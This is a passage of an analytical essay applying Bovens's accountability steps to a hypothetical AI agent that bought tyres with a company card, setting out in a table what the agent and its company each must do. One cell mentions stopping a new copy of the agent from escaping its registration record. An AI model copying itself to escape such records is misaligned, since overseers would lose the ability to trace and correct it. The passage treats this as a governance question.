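Applied to the tyres, Bovens's steps divide as follows:

| Step | What the agent can do now | What people or companies must do |
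|---|---|---|
| Being an actor that a forum can find | Keep one registered name, record and account | Issue the registration and stop a new copy from escaping the record |
| Explaining | Supply a log and state its reasons | Keep the old versions, run the replays and explain why the agent had a card |
| Justifying | Produce arguments for the purchase | Defend the decision to let it buy without approval |
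| Answering questions | Reply to as many as the forum asks | Give the forum access to the reasoning and check the replies |
| Facing consequences | Undergo correction, suspension or deletion | Pay the loss and take any blame |

The agent does best at the steps that consist of supplying information, which Bovens regards as only the start of accountability. If the agent gave more accurate reasons, it would do those steps better, but that would not justify the company's decision to give it a card.

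Payment could move to the middle column if an agent earned money and kept it in a registered fund. Even then, somebody would have to check that the fund was large enough and stop the agent from trading when the money ran out.
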